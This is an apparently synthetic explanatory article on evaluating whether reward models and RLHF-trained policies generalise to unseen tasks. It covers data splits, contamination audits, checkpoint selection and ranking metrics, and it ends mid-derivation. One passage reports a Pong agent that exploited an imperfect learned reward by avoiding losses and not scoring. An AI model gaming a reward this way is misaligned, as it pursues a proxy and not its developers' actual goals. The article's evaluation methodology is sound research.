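# Testing whether reward models and the policies trained on them generalise to unseen tasks

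## Reward models, policies and what an unseen task is

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a numerical score to a response or a course of action. A higher score should mean better behaviour. Developers use reward models where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with a good summary or a tidy table. A second model, the policy, writes the summary or moves the robot arm. Developers first fit the reward model to comparisons made by people or other models, then fine-tune the policy to earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

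The comparisons always come from a limited set of tasks. People later give the finished policy other tasks, and developers reuse the reward model to score behaviour for which nobody collected comparisons. To test whether both models still work in these cases, researchers keep some tasks out of training and measure performance on them. The reward model and the policy have separate training histories, so a task can be new to one but not to the other, which complicates all such tests.

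### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same task and a label that marks the better one. For a language model, the responses are two answers to one prompt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people made comparisons more consistently.

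A reward model is usually a language model with a linear layer added at the end. The language model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a long list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and the linear layer turns that list into a single score, $r(x,y)$ (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*).

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the labels. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

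$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points predicting how often one beats the other.

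Training adjusts the reward model until the labels that people actually gave become as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, this amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

over $N$ pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to the sum, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the correction. Since people slip even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the human answers at random.

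This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change it, so the training data don't determine whether a 3 on one task is better than a 1 on another. Most tests of reward models therefore compare items within a task and report pairwise accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which the better item gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

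### How a policy learns from the reward model

Once the reward model is trained, it scores the policy's responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores are reliable only for behaviour close to what appeared in the comparisons, and a policy optimised for them without constraint can move outside that range. Christiano and colleagues saw this on Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys. To address this, they kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed.

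Work on language models added a penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a model that had already learned to summarise by imitating human examples, and fine-tuned it to maximise

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy under training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to give a certain response. The deduction is then 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3 points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term: it keeps the policy from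 collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it holds the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained.

The second reason is weaker on a new task. The penalty measures distance from the starting model, whose responses on a familiar task resemble those in the comparisons. On an unfamiliar task, the starting model's responses may be unlike anything the reward model has learned to rank, in which case staying close to them offers less protection.

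### New instances and new tasks

Early work hardly raised the question of unseen tasks. Christiano and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, using contractors' comparisons for that task alone (700 for a robot task and 5,500 for a game). Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy on Reddit posts, then tried both on news articles. Developers now expect general-purpose reward models to cover tasks that nobody listed beforehand. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 language reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains, from mathematics to safety. For robots, *RoboReward* (2026) presents models that take a text description of a task and a video of the attempt, and return a grade from 1 to 5.

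Whether such a model has "generalised" depends on what changed between training and test. A task here is a goal together with the setting in which it must be reached, and one task has many instances. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, distinguish parametric from non-parametric changes, using 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. Moving the puck that the arm must reach is a parametric change and gives a new instance of the same task, because a few coordinates describe the whole difference. Replacing the puck with a window that the arm must open is a non-parametric change and gives a new task, because no such adjustment turns one into the other. They argue that an agent that has practised only variations of one narrow task is very unlikely to quickly learn to open a door if it has never dealt with doors.

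The line is less sharp than the definition suggests, since Yu and colleagues note that closing a drawer and pushing a block look almost the same from some starting positions. Usage also varies. Earlier benchmarks counted each running speed or direction of a simulated robot as a separate task, so a claim of success on "unseen tasks" may refer only to unseen speeds. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) re-ran standard methods on the benchmark and report modest success on new tasks and less difficulty when only positions change. Their rewards came from hand-written programs, so the finding concerns how policies learn, not the quality of learned rewards.

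An ordinary random test split measures only the easier kind of transfer, to new examples of tasks seen in training. If a researcher shuffles 10,000 preference pairs, 500 from each of 20 tasks, and sets aside a tenth for testing, each task supplies about 50 test pairs and leaves about 450 in the training set. A reward model that had learned 20 unrelated sets of rules could still do very well on this test.

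To measure generalisation to unseen tasks, researchers must divide the data by task before they divide it by example. *RoboReward* keeps task descriptions disjoint across its training, validation and test sets. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that estimates a robot's progress from video, on both seen and unseen tasks. A "seen" test video is a new video of a task that occurs in training, which corresponds to what a random split would have tested. An "unseen" one shows a task that the researchers excluded from the training instructions. For executions without setbacks, each group has 1,043 videos, each of a different task.

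A reward model for language can rank pairs well on a test split of its own training collection and much less well on other collections. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness. It ranked 79.3% of pairs correctly in HelpSteer3's test split, 73.5% in another helpfulness collection, UltraFeedback, and 61.0% in a third, Anthropic Helpful. Part of the 18.3-point drop on Anthropic Helpful reflects a harder or noisier test, since a model of the same size trained on that collection reached only 72.6% there. This accounts for roughly 6.7 points, leaving roughly 11.6 for the change of source. Le and colleagues caution that the collections also differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules all at once, so even those 11.6 points cannot be attributed to new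 tasks alone.

A prompt can also be new without the task being new, as with an unreleased mathematics question. Most of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* are unreleased questions from real users, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the older RewardBench. However, the format also changed. The reward model must now pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. The drop is good evidence that the new benchmark is harder, but weaker evidence about how reward models perform on unseen tasks.

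### Four cases

Since the reward model and the policy each may or may not have trained on a given task, there are four possible situations.

| Case | Reward model trained on the task | Policy trained on the task | Question that a test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Does the method work on the tasks for which developers built it? |
| 2 | Yes | No | Does the policy's skill carry over to a task that it has not practised? |
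| 3 | No | Yes | Can the reward model teach a task for which it had no comparisons? |
| 4 | No | No | Does the whole arrangement extend to tasks for which nobody prepared it? |

Case 1, in which a policy is tested on new examples of the task it was trained on, is the reference point. When Stiennon and colleagues tested on held-out Reddit posts, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

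In case 2, the reward model covers the task, but the policy was not trained on it. If further fine-tuning on that task with the same reward model raises success, lack of training explains at least part of the shortfall. Without that step, cases 2 and 4 can look identical. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that policies trained on one Meta-World task did worse on others. Assigning such a decline to case 2 or case 4 requires knowing which tasks the reward covered.

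Case 3 depends most on the reward model, because its errors on the new task directly affect the policy's training. The first step in a test is to evaluate the reward model alone. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tests a model trained on opening a drawer on scoring attempts at closing one. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) leaves three Meta-World tasks out of fine-tuning and checks whether the model can tell which of two moments in an attempt deserves the higher reward. The same paper notes that success at this does not necessarily mean that the model can guide an agent to the goal. The second step is therefore to train a policy on the new task and judge its success by an independent score, such as one from a human check or a program, rather than by the reward model used in training. *FARM* (2026), on the control of wireless networks, comes close to a full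 case 3. It trains a new controller on a new task with a reward model that is frozen except for a small part, which adapts to the new task, so the task is not wholly unseen.

Stiennon and colleagues' test on news articles is an early example of case 4. Neither the policy nor the reward model had been fine-tuned on news. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries that labellers rated almost as highly as those of a similar-sized model fine-tuned on news summaries. The reward model of that size agreed with the labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. A smaller reward model agreed with them on 62.4%. The result is encouraging, but the task was only mildly new, because the goal was still a short and faithful summary and only the text changed.

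In all four cases, "unseen" has to specify the stage of training from which the task is absent. A task that is missing from a language model's preference pairs may still have been covered at length in pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a large body of text. The label also fails to distinguish between tasks when a model has been trained on none of them. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a study of monitors that watch robots for failure, leaves the general reward model Robometer out of its comparison of seen and unseen tasks because users typically apply Robometer without any training on the tasks at hand, so every task would count as unseen.

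### Twenty tasks and five more

In a made-up but ordinary experiment, developers fine-tune a policy on 20 tasks and hold out five others for testing. By an independent score, the policy succeeds 80% of the time on the 20 training tasks and 60% of the time on the five held-out tasks. The generalisation gap, which is the average on seen tasks minus the average on unseen tasks, is 20 percentage points. The experiment's size is realistic, since the two standard Meta-World tests of new tasks train on 10 or 45 tasks and both hold out five.

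The description doesn't specify which case applies. The five tasks belong to case 4 if the preference pairs came only from the same 20 tasks, and to case 2 if the pairs also covered the five. The two percentages also don't show how the starting model performed before fine-tuning, whether the five tasks were harder, or how much the 20-point gap would have changed with a different five.

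## Choosing the held-out tasks and keeping them unseen

In the made-up experiment, the gap would probably have been smaller than 20 points if the five held-out tasks had been similar to the training tasks, and larger if they had been very different. Readers can therefore learn little from a held-out result unless they know how the tasks differ from the training tasks and what the developers did to keep them unseen. Establishing that a task was kept unseen is harder than it looks, because a task can influence a model at several stages, including after training, when developers choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

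### Degrees of novelty

Suppose developers have trained a robot's policy on kitchen tasks such as putting a red cup on a shelf and a bowl in a drawer. They can choose held-out tasks that differ slightly or greatly from those in training.

| What is new | Example | What success shows | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Place the crimson mug on the rack" | The policy tolerates this phrasing | Whether it uses the instruction at all |
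| Object | A green jar instead of the cup | Its movements still work with this object | Whether it recognised the jar or reached for the usual spot |
| Combination of known parts | Put the red cup in the drawer | It can recombine a known object and a known destination | Whether it can do anything it has never practised |
| Task in a known environment | Wipe the shelf | Some skill carries over to a new goal | How much the familiar kitchen helped |
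| Task family | Fold a towel | Some skill carries over to another kind of activity | Whether other families would give the same result |
| Environment or interface | The cup task in another kitchen, or with another arm | The skill does not depend on one room or machine | Whether new goals would also succeed there |

The same changes apply to a reward model, but it ranks attempts instead of making them. For the new combination, it must score an attempt that leaves the cup in the drawer above one that leaves it on the shelf, even if every training comparison involving the cup favoured the shelf. Writing tasks can vary in similar ways, from a reworded request for a summary to a cover letter or an edit inside a spreadsheet.

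The table runs roughly from near to far, but it isn't a scale of difficulty. Intuition can be badly wrong here, as the benchmark LIBERO shows. LIBERO is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks widely used to test vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by its instruction, objects, surroundings, range of starting states and condition for success. In the standard LIBERO test, only the starting states differ from training, and the objects' starting positions differ by amounts people can barely see. The test therefore measures performance on new but very similar instances of seen tasks.

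Zhou and colleagues then changed one component at a time. They altered the objects' appearance, moved the objects, paraphrased the instruction or replaced the surroundings. In a further condition they changed the task itself, by naming a different target or action, but used only objects and actions that occur in training. This last condition tests a new combination of known parts. They ran three policies, each 50 times per task. The *LIBERO PRO Webpage* gives these success rates for a suite of ten tasks with different goals:

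| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Objects' appearance | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Wording | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Surroundings | 98% | 39% | 46% |
| Objects' positions | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | At most 4% on any task |

Moving an object creates only a new instance of the same task, yet it lowered success far more than rewording the instruction or recolouring the object. The 38% average for π0.5 combines four tasks on which the policy succeeded at least 88% of the time with six on which it never succeeded. On the three other suites, its average after position changes was between 8% and 20%. The paper's headline claim of a collapse from over 90% to 0.0% fits the results for position and task changes, but not the other results in the table.

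A policy that ignores its instruction will do just as well when the instruction is reworded, so the high scores after rewording don't show that the policies understand language. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with nonsense, the arm followed almost the same path, and it did so again when they removed the target object. These are example runs, not success rates, but together with the zero scores they make memorised movements a convincing explanation. Because all three policies learned by imitating demonstrations, the results are relevant to policies and test design but provide no evidence about learned rewards.

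Practice has only partly changed. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses the perturbed suites, with 20 attempts on each of ten tasks, and reports each type of change separately so that readers can distinguish robustness to appearance from transfer to new tasks. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still reports its simulated LIBERO result as an average of 97.6% on the standard suites, but adds generalisation tests on a real robot.

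### Ways to split the data

A random split by example tests only new examples of seen tasks, and some of those examples can be inferred from the training set. Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, yield three preference pairs. If the training set includes A over B and B over C, a reward model that has learned both will necessarily rank the held-out pair, A over C, correctly. Developers can prevent this by keeping all examples from one source on the same side of the split. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, built about 34,000 dialogue samples from film clips, many of them successive turns of the same conversation. They split the samples by clip identifier so that no clip supplied both training and test samples, though the same film or character can still appear on both sides.

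Training a model on some of a benchmark's examples can improve its score on the others, even when the examples are unrelated. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in stories, into random halves of 125 problems. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on worked solutions to one half. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%, almost level with the 87.9% on the half used for training. On TrueDetective, a separate benchmark of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed near 28%. The model had learned something about MuSR problems in general that didn't improve its score on TrueDetective, although TrueDetective is a weak check because guessing already gives about 24%. The effect was smaller on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises,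 where the same procedure raised accuracy on the half not used for training by only 2.4 points.

*RoboReward* splits its data by task description, so all examples with the same description go into either the training set or the held-out set. This method counts "put the red cup on the shelf" and "place the crimson mug on the rack" as two tasks because the wording differs, so one could be used for training and the other held out. Developers can reduce this problem by grouping descriptions by meaning before splitting the data.

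A split by task family puts all the tasks in a family on the same side of the split. The best-known early example comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They counted a dataset as unseen only if every dataset in its cluster was absent from training, whereas earlier work had often required only that the dataset itself be absent.

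Their clusters still overlapped. Recognising a paraphrase is much like judging whether two sentences imply each other, so they also removed the paraphrase cluster from training when they tested inference, and vice versa. The instructions created another overlap because some templates reversed the task for variety. For example, a sentiment dataset also supplied requests to write a film review, so a dataset in a classification cluster can also teach a writing task.

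Wei and colleagues left out one task cluster at a time, training a separate model on the remaining clusters and testing it on the missing one. Each training run took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. FLAN's published scores therefore measure a training recipe rather than a single model. This method makes good use of scarce tasks because each cluster serves for both training and testing, but developers who adjust the recipe between rounds have in effect seen every cluster. Fine-tuning helped the largest models on held-out clusters but hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, a failure that a test on seen tasks could have missed.

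A split by date tests on material that appeared after the models' training data ended. Chen and Wu (2026) studied search systems in *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization*, using a collection released after the training cutoffs of all their search and reward models. However, newly released material may contain older content, such as a new exercise that restates an old one. This protection is also temporary. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies of a new benchmark soon spread through code repositories, forums and derived datasets, where the next round of data collection can pick them up.

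### Five stages at which a task can be seen

Splitting the data used after pretraining cannot keep a task out of pretraining itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains that benchmark questions enter pretraining data directly, through copies of the benchmark's files, and indirectly, through blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions. Earlier audits collected in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* found significant overlap for over 16% of MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, with Llama 2. With other models, they found it for up to 91.8% of some multilingual benchmarks. The audits defined overlap differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

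The fullest recent search is by Spiesberger and colleagues, who could inspect Olmo 3's training data because its developers publish it. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, and converted each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test question, they retrieved the training items with the closest embeddings. A language model then judged whether learning to solve each retrieved item would be enough to solve the test question. If so, they called the item a semantic duplicate. They found semantic duplicates for at least 76% of the CodeForces programming problems and every MBPP exercise, but none for MuSR.

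The definition is broad because it includes training items that pose a more general problem. One of the MBPP matches is a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise so common that any large collection of code will probably contain it. The figure of 100% can therefore arise without developers copying the test, but it does make MBPP a poor test of how a model handles unseen programming tasks.

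Ordinary filters miss almost all such duplicates because they look for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the filters described in several model releases on the duplicates they had found. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions and synthetic data can also remain after exact copies are removed.

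Developers can report how similar each held-out task is to its nearest training task, but the nearest task often isn't a duplicate even when the training data contain one. For 28% of CodeForces problems, the closest match was a semantic duplicate, but 76% had a duplicate somewhere in the top 100 matches from each training dataset. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained on close matches that were not duplicates, benchmark scores didn't improve, and accuracy on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. A useful report would therefore list several neighbours for each held-out task and say whether each is a duplicate. Where the pretraining data are secret, outsiders cannot run this search and have to rely on the developer's account or compare the dates of the tasks and the training data.

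Olmo 3's preference data, the second stage, also contained semantic duplicates of both programming benchmarks. For *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for fine-tuning language models, developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used a simpler audit. They marked a test question as overlapping if more than half of its tokens (words or pieces of words) fell within runs of eight tokens shared with a single training prompt. They treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any evaluation, and removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset this way. They checked only the prompts, because models often regenerate the responses. For a reward model, it makes sense to search the responses too, since a preferred response may contain the solution to a held-out task. For robot videos, the equivalent is to compare task descriptions and trace the recordings to their source.

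Policy training is the third stage at which test tasks can leak, sometimes verbatim. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, although the Olmo team reports results on that benchmark. The team has since corrected the error. For an agent or a robot, an audit has to cover the training environments as well as the prompts. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO-Pro & LIBERO-Plus Benchmark*, a guide for a software library, covers reinforcement learning on the LIBERO-PRO suite. The suite's perturbations can no longer serve as unseen test conditions for a policy trained that way.

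A fourth route is training material written with the test in mind, which can prepare a model for the kind of question it will face even if no test question leaks. The Ai2 developers wanted their model to follow precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They generated 29,980 training prompts covering the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, a benchmark for this skill. They also built a second benchmark, IFEval-OOD, with 52 constraints outside that list. When they removed this data and similar synthetic data for mathematics and coding, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 72.8% to 53.6% on IFEval but went from 17.6% to 18.0% on IFEval-OOD. The prompts had taught the model the listed constraints and almost nothing that carried over to others. The later benchmark IFBench also tests for this gap.

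This route can be open. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* offers a training dataset for LIBERO-Plus, another set of perturbed LIBERO tests. Training on varied conditions is a sensible way to make a robot more robust, but a later score on the same kinds of variation measures how well the robot handles what it has practised. To audit this stage, developers can record which benchmarks the people writing prompts and augmentations had looked at. They can then repeat the Ai2 comparison by removing the targeted data and checking whether the score on a neighbouring test falls too.

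Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how much a realistic rate of leakage can raise scores. They replaced 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with four rewritten versions of each problem in half of MuSR. This matched the rate per question they had estimated for MBPP. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained without the rewritten problems. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the clean copy getting worse during training. The experiment tested models that answer questions, so the effect on a reward model's rankings could be larger or smaller. Still, the gain is about half the 20-point gap in the made-up experiment, so leakage could hide a real failure to generalise.

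### Choosing a checkpoint is a form of training

The fifth stage, choosing the final model, leaves no trace in the training data. A training run produces many checkpoints, and developers also try different settings, such as the strength of the KL penalty. If they keep the version that scores best on the held-out tasks, those scores have helped determine the final model, as a training signal would.

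Part of the resulting error is luck. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60% on five held-out tasks, and that developers test each one with 20 attempts per task, or 100 attempts in total. The measured rate for one checkpoint has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The expected maximum of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is roughly

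$$60\% + 1.87 \times 4.9\% \approx 69\%$$

The developers would report 69% for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, making the gap to the 80% on training tasks look nearly half smaller than it is. More attempts would reduce this error, but not the error from selecting checkpoints that really are better on those five tasks but no better on others.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) measured how the method of choosing training settings affects results in image classification. Their testbed, DomainBed, trains classifiers on images from several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests them on a domain left out of training. They compared three ways of choosing among 20 settings. The first uses images held back from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the missing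 domains. The third uses images from the test domain itself. They call this third method an oracle and do not accept it as valid benchmarking.

The choice of selection method mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to ignore such unstable links, scored 51.8% with selection on the training domains, 36.3% with selection by leaving domains out, and 70.2% with the oracle. Ordinary training scored 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation therefore appears almost 12 points better with the oracle, but has no advantage with selection on the training domains. Averaged over all seven datasets, the oracle added only about two points to ordinary training, so the size of the distortion depends heavily on the data. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain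 Generalization* (2023) adds that selection on the test domain favours methods with more settings to adjust, since each setting is another chance to fit that domain.

Choosing a model by its performance on seen tasks avoids leaking information about the held-out tasks, but may not pick the model that generalises best. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that checkpoints with high accuracy on the training domains often did poorly on the unseen one, and suggests that misleading features shared by the training and validation images were a major cause. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) still selects models on the training domains to prevent leakage, but acknowledges that this may not be the best guide. Developers need a separate set of tasks that are absent from training and that they are willing to use for choosing a model,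 since those tasks can no longer count as unseen in the final test.

The Ai2 developers made decisions using a development suite and kept a second suite, designed through a separate process, whose scores they did not examine until development was over. Each skill had a benchmark in both suites. Between the first and last stages of fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 64.9% to 68.8% on the development benchmarks and from 29.9% to 32.4% on the unseen ones. The decisions carried over to the unseen suite on average, but less evenly for individual skills. In mathematics, the development score rose by 12.2 points and the unseen score by 3.1. In coding, the unseen score fell from 11.5% to 7.4%, a difference of only about six problems. These results do not test a separate reward model, because the later stages trained the model directly on preference pairs and then with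 programmed checks.

The mathematics result also shows how a scoring program can distort a held-out test. The development benchmark often required answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the model kept using it on the unseen benchmark, which didn't ask for it. The notation interfered with the model's working and caused the program that extracted its answers to fail. *Tulu 3* attributes the smaller gain on the unseen benchmark mainly to formatting, so that gain doesn't measure mathematical skill alone.

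### Training, development and final tasks

To keep the final test tasks unseen, developers can divide the tasks into three groups before training starts. The reward model learns from comparisons on the training tasks, and the policy practises on the same tasks. Developers don't train either model on the development tasks, but they may test on them as often as they like and use the scores to choose checkpoints, settings and stopping points. They keep the final tasks out of both training and these choices, and test on them only once. *RoboReward* uses a three-way split of this kind for a reward model.

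With the 25 tasks of the made-up experiment, developers might use 15 for training, five for development and five for the final test. They would first group close relatives, so that "put the cup on the shelf" and "put the mug on the rack" can't end up in different sets. They would then search the preference data, the policy's training data and, where they have access, the pretraining data for near-copies of the final tasks. Holding out tasks narrows the range of training tasks, which matters because FLAN's results on held-out clusters generally improved as Wei and colleagues added more clusters to training. Developers can recover some of that range by choosing their settings with the development tasks, then retraining on the training and development tasks together before running the final test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did something similar in DomainBed, where they left out each training domain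 in turn to choose the settings and then retrained on all the training domains. Whether five final tasks are enough is a separate statistical question.

Developers who score the held-out tasks only once need a scoring program that already works. The Ai2 developers refined their prompts and answer extraction on older models, which reduced the need for repairs after the final scores came in, though it didn't prevent the trouble with LaTeX. If a repair is still necessary, developers can publish the scores from before and after it. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a control benchmark from the same field. A gain on the target benchmark alone suggests that the model has learned the benchmark more than the skill. The model has to score well above chance on the control.

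The rule needs adjusting in case 3, where the policy trains on the final task and the task is new only to the reward model. Developers can still use development tasks to choose the length of training and all other settings, then train the policy against the reward model's scores and apply the independent score only to the finished policy. If they stop training when the independent score peaks, that score has influenced the training. Once they use the result to improve either model, the final tasks become development tasks, and the next version needs new final tasks.

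## Scoring a reward model on tasks it was not trained on

Developers can test a reward model on held-out tasks before training any policy. They collect attempts at each task, have people or a program label them, and compare the labels with the reward model's scores. Their conclusion depends on the measure, how they average over tasks, and the baselines.

### Measures of ranking

Pairwise accuracy depends on how ties are counted. Razin and colleagues give a tie half credit, whereas Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, count it as an error. If a reward model gives equal scores in 30% of pairs and ranks 80% of the rest correctly, its accuracy is 71% with half credit for ties and 56% with none. Ties are rare when a linear layer produces the score but common when a language model is asked for a grade. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, averaged ten grades per response from each of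 two commercial models and still found ties in 27% and 36% of pairs. Ties probably explain why one prompted model in Zhou and Li's test scored 43.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight, whether the worse response is dangerous or slightly clumsy. It also doesn't show how often the best response outscores all the others. The share of prompts on which this happens is called best-of-several accuracy, and it suits developers who sample several responses and keep one. With four responses, guessing gives 25%. A model that is right on 70% of pairs would pick the best of four only 34% of the time if its three comparisons were independent (0.7³). The best trained reward model in Zhou and Li's test had a pairwise accuracy of 70.0% and picked the best response 49.2% of the time, so its errors must cluster on certain prompts. Best-of-several accuracy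 ignores the order of the remaining responses, so choosing the second-best response counts the same as choosing the worst.

Kendall's tau compares two complete orderings of the same $n$ items:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that both orderings rank the same way, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated orderings give about 0. Without ties, tau is pairwise accuracy on a different scale, so an accuracy of 70% corresponds to a tau of 0.4. Like pairwise accuracy, tau gives no extra weight to errors at the top of the ranking, so swapping the top two of four items lowers it by as much as swapping the bottom two.

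Researchers often test a reward model on robot videos by measuring the correlation between its score and time in a successful attempt. A robot should get closer to its goal as the video proceeds, so the score should rise, and nobody has to label anything. However, a model that had learned only to estimate how much time had passed would get a perfect result, and would give equally high scores to the end of a failed attempt. The measure also penalises a model for correctly lowering its score when the robot drops a cup. A test therefore needs failed attempts as well as successful ones.

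### Grades and probabilities

When attempts have true grades, as on *RoboReward*'s scale from 1 to 5, developers can compute the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true grades. A low error doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. If the true grades are spread evenly over the scale, a model that always predicts 3 has an error of 1.2 but cannot rank the attempts. A model whose scores are all 1.5 points too high has a larger error but ranks every attempt correctly.

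Calibration concerns probabilities. A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs for which it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that response 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into $B$ bins by their probability and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{freq}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

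Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, $\text{conf}_b$ is their average probability, and $\text{freq}_b$ is how often the predicted event happened. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to reward models on RewardBench 2 by converting the scores of four responses into the probability that each was the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the rankings by calibration and by accuracy did not match perfectly. They matched best on safety and on spotting off-topic responses, and worst on mathematics and precise instructions. The suggested explanation is that a small error can ruin a mathematical answer, so a model's confidence is a weaker guide to whether the answer is correct.

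A calibrated reward model may still be useless. If the two responses in each pair are in random order, a model that always gives the first a 50% chance of being better is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them. Pooling tasks can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model is 80% confident on every pair but correct on 95% of pairs from seen tasks and 65% from unseen ones. With equal numbers of each, the pooled calibration error is zero, although the model is 15 points too confident on the unseen tasks. Developers should therefore compute calibration separately for each held-out task.

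### Why scores are not comparable across tasks

These probabilities describe comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that uses such as safety filters need a further calibration step. The reason is the undetermined constant for each prompt, which a short calculation makes exact. Add any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone to the reward:

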